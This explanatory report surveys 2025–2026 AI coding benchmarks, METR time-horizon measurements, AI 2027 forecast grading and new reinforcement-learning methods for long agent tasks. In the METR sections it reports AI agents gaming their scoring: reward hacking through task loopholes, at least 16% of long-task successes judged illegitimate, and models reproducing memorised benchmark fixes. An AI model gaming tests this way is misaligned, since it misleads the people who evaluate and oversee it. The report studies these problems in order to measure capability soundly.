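The benchmark itself was partly to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

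In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests failed unless the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions did not give. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for things the instructions did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

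About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and no others would score about 84%, so even a perfect programmer could not expect to reach 85% without luck or inside knowledge. This makes the year-end score of 81% look better, but the faulty tasks do not explain the whole miss in mid-2025, when the best model was still about nine points below 84%.

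The tasks come from public projects, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the instructions did not, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it.

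Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them. OpenAI could not say how much of the recent improvement was real, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* pointed to a possible commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better. However, OpenAI reported the same problem in its own model, and others can easily check the faults it described in the tests.

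OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions with events up to the end of 2025. It concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule.

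The percentage is the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario, so 50% means that something progressed half as fast. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its pace was roughly 40% of the scenario's.

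| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to the central path | 1.04, or 0.66 against the graph first published |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
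| Largest training run | Growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 | Possibly behind |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | Rising from a higher starting point | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had assumed for the start | Behind |

The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines these results. The AI Futures Project graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The group instead averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got results between 58% and 66%. This choice makes sense because computing power is an input, and the group wanted to know what companies had achieved with it. A note from July 2026 puts the pace at "more like 75%".

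The choice of comparison matters as much as the averaging. Readers who remembered the erroneous graph could reasonably think the higher grade for the time horizon was generous.

The descriptive predictions leave more room for interpretation, and the authors graded themselves. They rated their prediction that coding agents would begin to work more like employees as fairly accurate, although the scenario described people giving agents instructions through Slack or Teams, and few did. They thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than expected. They were wrong about the race between companies. They had predicted that the leader would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but it was at most two months ahead.

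Some readers thought these grades were too kind. One pointed out that the authors had never said how often a company must update a model for the updates to count as "frequent", or which company they thought was in the lead. Another asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when, on his reading of the April graph, that model should have had an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was under half an hour on METR's original tasks. The text describes Agent-1 as a fast programmer that is poor at long tasks, which is much closer to the models of late 2025 than the Agent-1 on the graph.

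The most important disagreement was about the progress multiplier, since the scenario's later events depend on it. One reader was surprised by its low grade, because coding had improved so much during the year, and suspected that the AI Futures Project was underestimating how much AI helped. The group replied that it had mainly lowered its estimate for early 2025, which it had made before seeing METR's trial. The multiplier had risen since then, but from a lower starting point than it had assumed. Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI had doubled their coding output. Even if that is right, the AI Futures Project expects research as a whole to have sped up much less, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

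## Early and mid-2026: longer tasks, and a measure at its limit

Programmers noticed a large change in November 2025, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure it. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but by May it was warning that it could no longer measure the best models reliably.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and changed 53. All the new tasks came from HCAST, the larger of the two sets of longer tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. The tasks that METR removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

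METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models. The table gives some of their 50% time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
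| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for recent models more precise. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the original suite. It estimated the lengths of the other 26.

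METR had also replaced Vivaria, its own program for running agents, with Inspect, an open-source one developed by AISI. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in both programs. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and chance.

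The new suite also changed the estimated trend. The doubling time depends on which models the trend line is fitted to, so METR reports one for each of three periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
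| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It reused their old results to calculate the doubling time for the longest period, which is partly why that figure barely changed.

Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 comes from lower estimates for old models. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the new one. About four-fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower score and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three because it covers the shortest period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

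### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figure for Opus 4.5 is somewhat too high.

For each agent, the fitting program should choose the horizon h and the slope β that make the agent's results most probable. As METR explains, the program had instead been maximising

C × L − β²

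where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve matches the results, and C was 10. The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting random variation in the data. Here it made every curve flatter than the results justified. METR raised C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with practically no effect.

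A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model because most of the suite's tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose an agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks, with enough data that the fitted curve must pass through that point. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so (h/2)^β = 4, where h is the 50% horizon in hours and β is the slope. A slope of 0.8 gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, while a slope of 0.7 gives 14.5 hours. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve shortens it. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the growth between old and new models and generally lowered 80% horizons.

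### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the suite

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's corrected estimate of its 50% time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, about twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and thought the task suite could hardly distinguish between models at this level. Her colleague David Rein also stressed, in a post that Lee quotes, that the measurement was extremely noisy.

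To put an upper limit on a model's ability, a tester needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. The fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should succeed 20% of the time on tasks about ten times as long as its 50% horizon, or around 120 hours. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and at that length the curve predicts success in 37% of attempts.

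A much better model would therefore score only slightly higher. With the same slope, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 56% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon about 72%. If all 31 of the suite's longest tasks took eight hours, the difference would be about five tasks. A few lucky attempts, or a few tasks that happen to suit one model, could account for it.

Some tasks do seem to have suited Opus 4.6. When METR used only the suite's private tasks, the model's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Almost all of the reduction came from removing the five remaining RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates had ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and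 simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, an agent has to improve a measurable result, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 also did especially well on similar tasks elsewhere. The improvement was probably genuine, but a few tasks of one type added nearly five hours to the model's horizon.

Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of the fit's sensitivity to failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so even occasional failures flatten the whole curve. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR partly avoided this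 problem by giving all models the same slope, which put the 50% horizon at a little over eight hours. This curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than the others METR tried.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculated that about 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors bias the results at the top of the range, because tasks whose length METR has overestimated are more likely to be among the longest in the suite. A model that completes those tasks gets too much credit.

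METR tried two ways of estimating the effect. When it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. The second method, SIMEX, starts by making the data worse. METR added random errors to the task lengths, creating 200 altered copies of the data for each amount of error, and calculated the horizon for each copy. It then fitted the relationship

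horizon with added error = reported horizon × e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added error relative to the error already present, and b measures how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for data with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The method depends on extending a trend to a region without data, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

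Most of METR's alternative calculations gave a figure below 12 hours. The gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is a little over one doubling, or three and a half to five months of progress at the rates METR measured for the periods since 2024 and 2023. An error of that size would matter little to a forecast for 2030, but more to the question of whether progress sped up in early 2026, because errors in task length had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

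The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure had never been precise enough to compare individual models. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The post calls for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. Longer tasks would help, but the overlap makes the measure look less able to compare models than it is. METR's intervals show how much a result might change with a new set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, unusually easy or hard tasks raise or lower both results together, so a direct comparison is more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

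### Claude Mythos Preview and successes that did not count

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. It listed the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. On the same page, METR said it had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its capacity was limited, and one evaluation usually took at least one or two weeks.

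The lower bound was consistent with what METR had seen inside AI companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the risk report's estimates for February and March.

| Models | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
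|---|---|---|
| Best public models | About 12 hours (5–61 hours) | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Companies' best internal models | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

By this stage the 80% horizon was more informative than the 50% horizon, because it still fell in a range where the suite had plenty of both shorter and longer tasks. For the public models, the upper end of the interval was about three times the lower end at 80% success, and 12 times at 50%.

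The central path of *AI 2027*, as the AI Futures Project restated it, implies that the 80% horizon for coding will reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Going from four hours to 120 would take almost five doublings, or more than a year even at 89 days each. Unless the trend sped up a great deal, coding horizons would therefore fall behind the scenario in the second half of 2026, after keeping close to it in 2025.

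Cheating became a larger source of error as tasks got longer. METR searches the records of an agent's attempts for signs of reward hacking, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious cases and can change the scores. According to Metavert, METR judged in the Frontier Risk Report that at least 16% of the attempts scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

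When an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, small differences in scoring can greatly change its estimated time horizon. As a rough example, suppose an agent appears to complete half of its 12-hour tasks, but 16% of those successes are illegitimate. Its true success rate is then 42%, and its odds of success fall from 1 to 0.72. If its success curve has a slope like that of Opus 4.6, and the whole curve moves by the same amount, its 50% horizon would be about seven hours instead of 12.

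With the suite near its limit, some analysts estimated horizons from other scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Nobody can check this rule for models that METR cannot measure. METR used Anthropic's version of the index when it investigated the company in the autumn. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such an index can show that progress has sped up, but it does not measure how long a job a model can finish.

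### Passing the tests and finishing the job

A more basic doubt is whether solutions that pass METR's automatic scoring should count as successes. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review agents' SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to an emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

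Counting only the changes that maintainers would accept could greatly shorten the time horizon. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests in half of its attempts at 50-minute tasks. If maintainers would accept only half of those passing changes, its success rate at that length is 25%, and its odds are one to three instead of even. On a curve with the slope of Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would fall from 50 minutes to about eight. This assumes that maintainers accept a larger share of passing changes on shorter tasks. If they rejected half at every length, the agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, and it would have no meaningful 50% horizon.

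A rejected change can still be useful. Human contributors also have changes sent back, and often need only a few minutes to fix the style or add a missing test. But the review is consistent with METR's 2025 finding that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the core of a change and left out its tests and documentation. The agents had improved much more at writing code that runs than at writing code that its maintainers would accept.

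On the other hand, METR's average may underestimate what an agent can do when a large job comes with a thorough automatic check. The blogger at emptysqua.re thinks the most important question about a task that takes a person a month is whether it has a "test oracle", a reliable way to tell whether the result is correct. If it has one, he expects models to succeed half the time within five years, perhaps with better scaffolds and prompts rather than much larger models. Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench fit this view, since an agent that can measure a program's speed after every edit can keep trying until the program runs faster. So does Willison's translation of a large program that already had an extensive set of tests.

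A single horizon for all software work therefore averages over very different cases. It is probably too low for large jobs that an agent can check as it goes, and too high for changes to a shared project, which have to satisfy its maintainers. Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests shorter horizons for ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October. Naam calculates that 80% horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time.

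### Marcus's objection

In 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the measure rested on a flawed premise. He praised the care that went into METR's tasks, one of which asks for a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. That task has a 3,000-word specification and takes an expert nearly 24 hours. But he found it strange to describe a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs, and then to rate an AI system by the length of problem it gets right only half the time. He also thought METR's announcements had dropped the careful qualifications in its technical paper. Readers were predicting that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy tasks of more than an hour, at a time when it could fail to circle the letter r in "strawberry".

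METR's later results support part of this criticism. If human time were a good guide to difficulty, a model that completes half of the tasks that take people 12 hours should hardly ever fail one that takes them a few minutes. Opus 4.6 failed enough of these short tasks to distort its curve. Witkin adds that a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of METR's tasks, whereas an error in real payment software could be expensive.

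How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how easily the user can check the results. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt will succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and a user who can easily test the results can find the attempt that worked. In practice, repetition helps less, because an agent such as GPT-5 always succeeds or always fails on many of the tasks near its time horizon. Without an easy way to check, the user cannot tell which attempts failed, and even an 80% success rate may be too low.

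Marcus's objection is weaker against the trend. Horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, so the growth is not an artefact of a low success threshold. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend, but it has too few tasks to test this.

### The new benchmarks of November 2026

METR had already described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. It published the replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to its full title, these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

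The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

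Two of the new tests concern judgement directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, a large part of METR's own work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how well benchmarks reflect real performance, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

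These results are more relevant to Kokotajlo's forecast than another doubling of the coding horizon would be. Designing a useful evaluation is close to what *AI 2027* calls research taste, which the scenario's agents still lack in early 2027. But the results are harder to interpret than those of a test that a program can score. "Useful" depends on the standards of a few METR employees, who may be hard to satisfy, and a result of zero doesn't show how close the best design came. The philosophy test at least compares the models with people, although good judgement about arguments may not carry over to choosing experiments.

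## 2026: methods for training on longer tasks

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time, as METR found, and training on them costs even more because a model has to attempt each one many times. The open projects of 2025 mostly trained agents on code repairs that take a few dozen steps. By 2026 researchers were also training agents to write whole programs, which can take hours and hundreds of commands per attempt. A single score at the end gives little information about so many steps. The record of an attempt can also grow longer than a model can read at once, and expensive chips may sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes.

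### Rewarding progress within an attempt

GRPO, which was used to train many of the 2025 agents, gives every step of an attempt the same credit or blame. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a small reward for each step that brings a software repair closer to completion, measured by the files the agent has found and the tests its code passes.

The file score, F, is the average over the files that matter for the repair, such as those that the human programmer changed. A file counts for 0.2 when its name appears in the agent's search results, and for 1 when the agent has read it. The test score is

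V = (share of failing tests now fixed) − 0.5 × (share of working tests now broken)

with a further 0.1 taken off if the agent has broken any working test at all. Overall progress is Φ = 0.05F + 0.2V, and the reward for a step is the change in Φ.

In a repair that involves two files and four failing tests, reading either file for the first time adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the reward, and an edit that fixes one test adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Reading the file again adds nothing. An agent that breaks a working test and then repairs it only regains what it lost. Earlier steps receive a share of later gains, starting at 18% for the step just before, because a good edit usually depends on the search that found the right code.

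The algorithm adds these rewards to the ordinary advantage, which here is an attempt's score minus the average score of the other attempts. The ordinary advantage ranges from −1 to 1, so the final outcome usually counts for much more than a single step. If every attempt fails, the ordinary advantage is zero, but the model can still learn from the step rewards.

Testing the code after every edit would slow the agent down, so Cui and colleagues repeat the agent's edits in a second copy of the software and run the tests there while it keeps working. This added about two seconds to an average attempt, in which the model spent more than five minutes generating text.

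After training on 1,952 Python tasks, the agent solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% after GRPO and 53.6% before training. On SWE-bench Pro it solved 39.3%, compared with 33.9% after GRPO and 30.8% before training. It also needed fewer turns than the agent trained with GRPO (82 instead of 114 on SWE-bench Verified). Leaving out the test rewards lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.1 points, and leaving out the file rewards lowered it by 1.8. Giving either reward too much weight also lowered the scores, perhaps because it discouraged exploration.

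*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses failed repairs to guide a second attempt. A failed repair normally contributes only a score of 0 to training, although the test output often shows what went wrong. After a failure, the program restores the original code and has the model try once more, with the rejected repair and the test output added to its instructions. Each attempt keeps its own score, so a success on the second try does not reward the repair that failed. The algorithm then compares all first and second attempts at the same task.

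The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On SWE-bench Verified, the FC-SWE model's first attempts succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% after GRPO and 27.9% before training. With a second attempt after each failure, the success rates rose to 52.8%, 48.5% and 36.3%. Only the FC-SWE model did better when it saw the failed repair and the test output than when it started afresh, which suggests that a small model needs practice at learning from its errors.

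The two-attempt scores are not comparable with ordinary results on the benchmark, because agents do not normally see the output of the tests that grade them. The first-attempt gain over GRPO, just under three points, is a fairer measure, although it came with up to twice as many training attempts per task.

### Finding successes to learn from

Step rewards do not make an agent succeed more often during training, and successes become rare when one mistake can ruin hours of work. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this scarcity and avoids starting every attempt from the beginning. After each turn, the system saves the environment's whole disk and the agent's history, so a new attempt can resume from the middle of an old one. It saves the disk as well because the history might refer to software that a new environment lacks.

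Each group of eight training attempts consists of two complete attempts and three branches from each. If both complete attempts fail, the same model reviews the test results, chooses points where recovery looks possible, and writes the next action for each branch. The weight update leaves out the review notes, so the model learns to take the better action without them.

The team trained Qwen3.8-27B on software repairs and tested it on three benchmarks. One of them, DeepSWE, is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name.

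| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that their method scored an average of 13.9 points higher than GRPO and took 39.5% less time per training step. But GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so a better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed the gap. The method's average gain over the untrained model, about 13 points, doesn't depend on how well GRPO was tuned.

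*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can learn long tasks from the final outcome alone. It attributes the poor results of earlier work to two faults in the training.

One fault is too few attempts per task, which leaves GRPO with too few groups that contain both successes and failures. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

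P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a hard task has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Some earlier projects removed the hardest tasks after finding that they harmed training. Pu and colleagues think those tasks only needed more attempts.

The other fault is what they call policy drift. When a model practises the same few tasks repeatedly, its choices can become so uniform that it stops exploring. To counter this, they penalise the model slightly for moving away from the original model's probabilities, and they make only one weight update from each batch of attempts, so that the model never learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

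They tested the method on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated applications. They trained Qwen3-14B for 90 rounds. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, for a total of about 259,000 attempts. The model's average success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the standard test, and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder test that includes applications absent from the training tasks.

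The team then retrained the model several times with one setting changed. The table gives the effect on the standard test.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two weight updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| Eight attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

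Each figure comes from a single run, so the small effect of partial credit could be chance. The paper notes that the run with eight attempts also had only a quarter of the training data. When applied to software repair with 16 attempts per task, the method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. This gain is relative to the untrained model, not to another training method.

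These results also bear on the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. After training, the model succeeded on AppWorld more often in a single attempt than it had in the best of four attempts before training. This is stronger evidence of new abilities than a modest gain in consistency would be, but four attempts are too few to establish what the original model could never do.

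### Why the results disagree

Differences in the compute needed for each attempt probably explain much of the disagreement. More attempts and more information from each attempt are partly substitutes, since either can help the model learn something from a hard task. AppWorld attempts take little enough compute to run 32 at a time, and with that many, the extra information adds little. For software repair, Pu and colleagues had enough compute for only half as many. FC-SWE and SPROUT begin with eight or fewer attempts per task, so information from failures should be more useful there. If a single attempt takes hours, running four times as many may take more compute than saving the agent's progress or testing its code along the way.

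Pu and colleagues gave partial reward by replacing the pass-or-fail score with the share of tests passed at the end, which still gives every step the same credit. SWE-MILE keeps the pass-or-fail score and adds separate rewards for individual steps. The failure of Pu and colleagues' method in AppWorld is therefore weak evidence against SWE-MILE's.

A third possibility is that small models need more help. Wu and others compared design choices in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which Pu and colleagues cite, and concluded that small models benefit from rewards introduced in stages. Pu and colleagues' result with a 14-billion-weight model is evidence against this being a general rule. A decisive test would give both approaches the same computing budget on the same long tasks.

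### Working text that outgrows the model's limit

Longer tasks also produce longer histories, which agents can shorten by summarising older working text, a process called compaction. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such training in detail. Several of the researchers worked on it as interns at Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

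1. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of room remain, the scaffold asks the model for a summary of the goal, the work so far, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
2. The scaffold replaces the history with this summary and, normally, the last two turns.
3. The agent continues, with up to three compactions per attempt.
4. Tests score the final result, and the algorithm uses that score to train both the actions and the summaries.

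A poor summary can ruin an attempt by leaving out a file's location or a command that has already failed. When the team changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

Compaction complicates credit assignment because it divides an attempt into separate pieces. If the algorithm scored each piece as if the task ended there, steps far from the end would receive too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages in each piece by

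(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. γ and λ are the discount settings, and their product is slightly below 1. If it were 0.9999, for example, a piece followed by 20,000 more tokens would keep about 14% of its original advantage. Leaving out this correction lowered the score of the larger model in their experiments from 66.4% to 63.0%.

The method uses PPO, which has a critic network, and makes only one attempt per task in each round. This avoids waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. The critic also gives a separate estimate for each new summary, whereas a method like GRPO would give all the pieces of an attempt the same advantage. A GRPO-based version scored only 61.8%.

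The table compares the results on SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB), a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction in the test | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE / TB | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE / TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 50.5% / 13.5% | 59.8% / 21.3% |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5% / 16.9% | 58.3% / 20.2% |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2% / 12.4% | 62.5% / 23.6% |
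| With compaction, but no training of summaries | Yes | 54.5% / 12.4% | 64.5% / 21.7% |
| Full method | Yes | 56.0% / 20.2% | 66.4% / 26.2% |

Ordinary training did not reliably prepare a model to work from summaries. After it, the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did worse with compaction than without it on both benchmarks. Training models to write the summaries as well added less than two points on SWE-bench Verified, where the team used only 200 tasks, and between four and eight on Terminal-Bench. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during this training.

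Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction but with a 160,000-token limit, twice the usual one. This version scored 64.0%, slightly below the full method. Compaction can therefore replace a larger limit, at least on these tasks. However, with three compactions the agent could use up to 320,000 tokens in all, so the result does not show that a summary preserves as much as the complete text.

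A final score still judges a summary only indirectly, because many later actions also affect the score. In November, *RECAP* (2026) proposed an additional training signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Attempts vary greatly in length, which wastes computing power. In one common arrangement, all the chips run attempts and then all switch to updating the weights, so most of them sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. In another, some chips only run attempts and others only train, so the training chips sit idle until enough attempts have finished.

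*QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes Alibaba's system for training on attempts that last hours and process around a million tokens. As the number of unfinished attempts falls, the system moves chips from running attempts to training, keeping enough to run the rest. With equal numbers of chips, it trained up to 1.85 times as fast as the switching arrangement and up to 1.78 times as fast as the fixed split, and reached similar scores.

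Starting attempts early keeps the chips busy, but the model that made them may be out of date by the time training uses them. Wang and colleagues calculate the average age, in training steps, as

φ + (μ − 1)/2

where φ is the number of extra batches in the queue and μ is the number of training steps between releases of new weights. With one extra batch and three steps per release, the average attempt is two steps old.

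The record of a long attempt now also branches like a tree, because the agent may compact its history, give parts of the job to other agents, or retry a step. QwenGyre counts text shared by several branches once and gives each attempt equal weight, however many branches it has. If time runs out, the system scores the unfinished work where possible instead of treating every timeout as the same failure.

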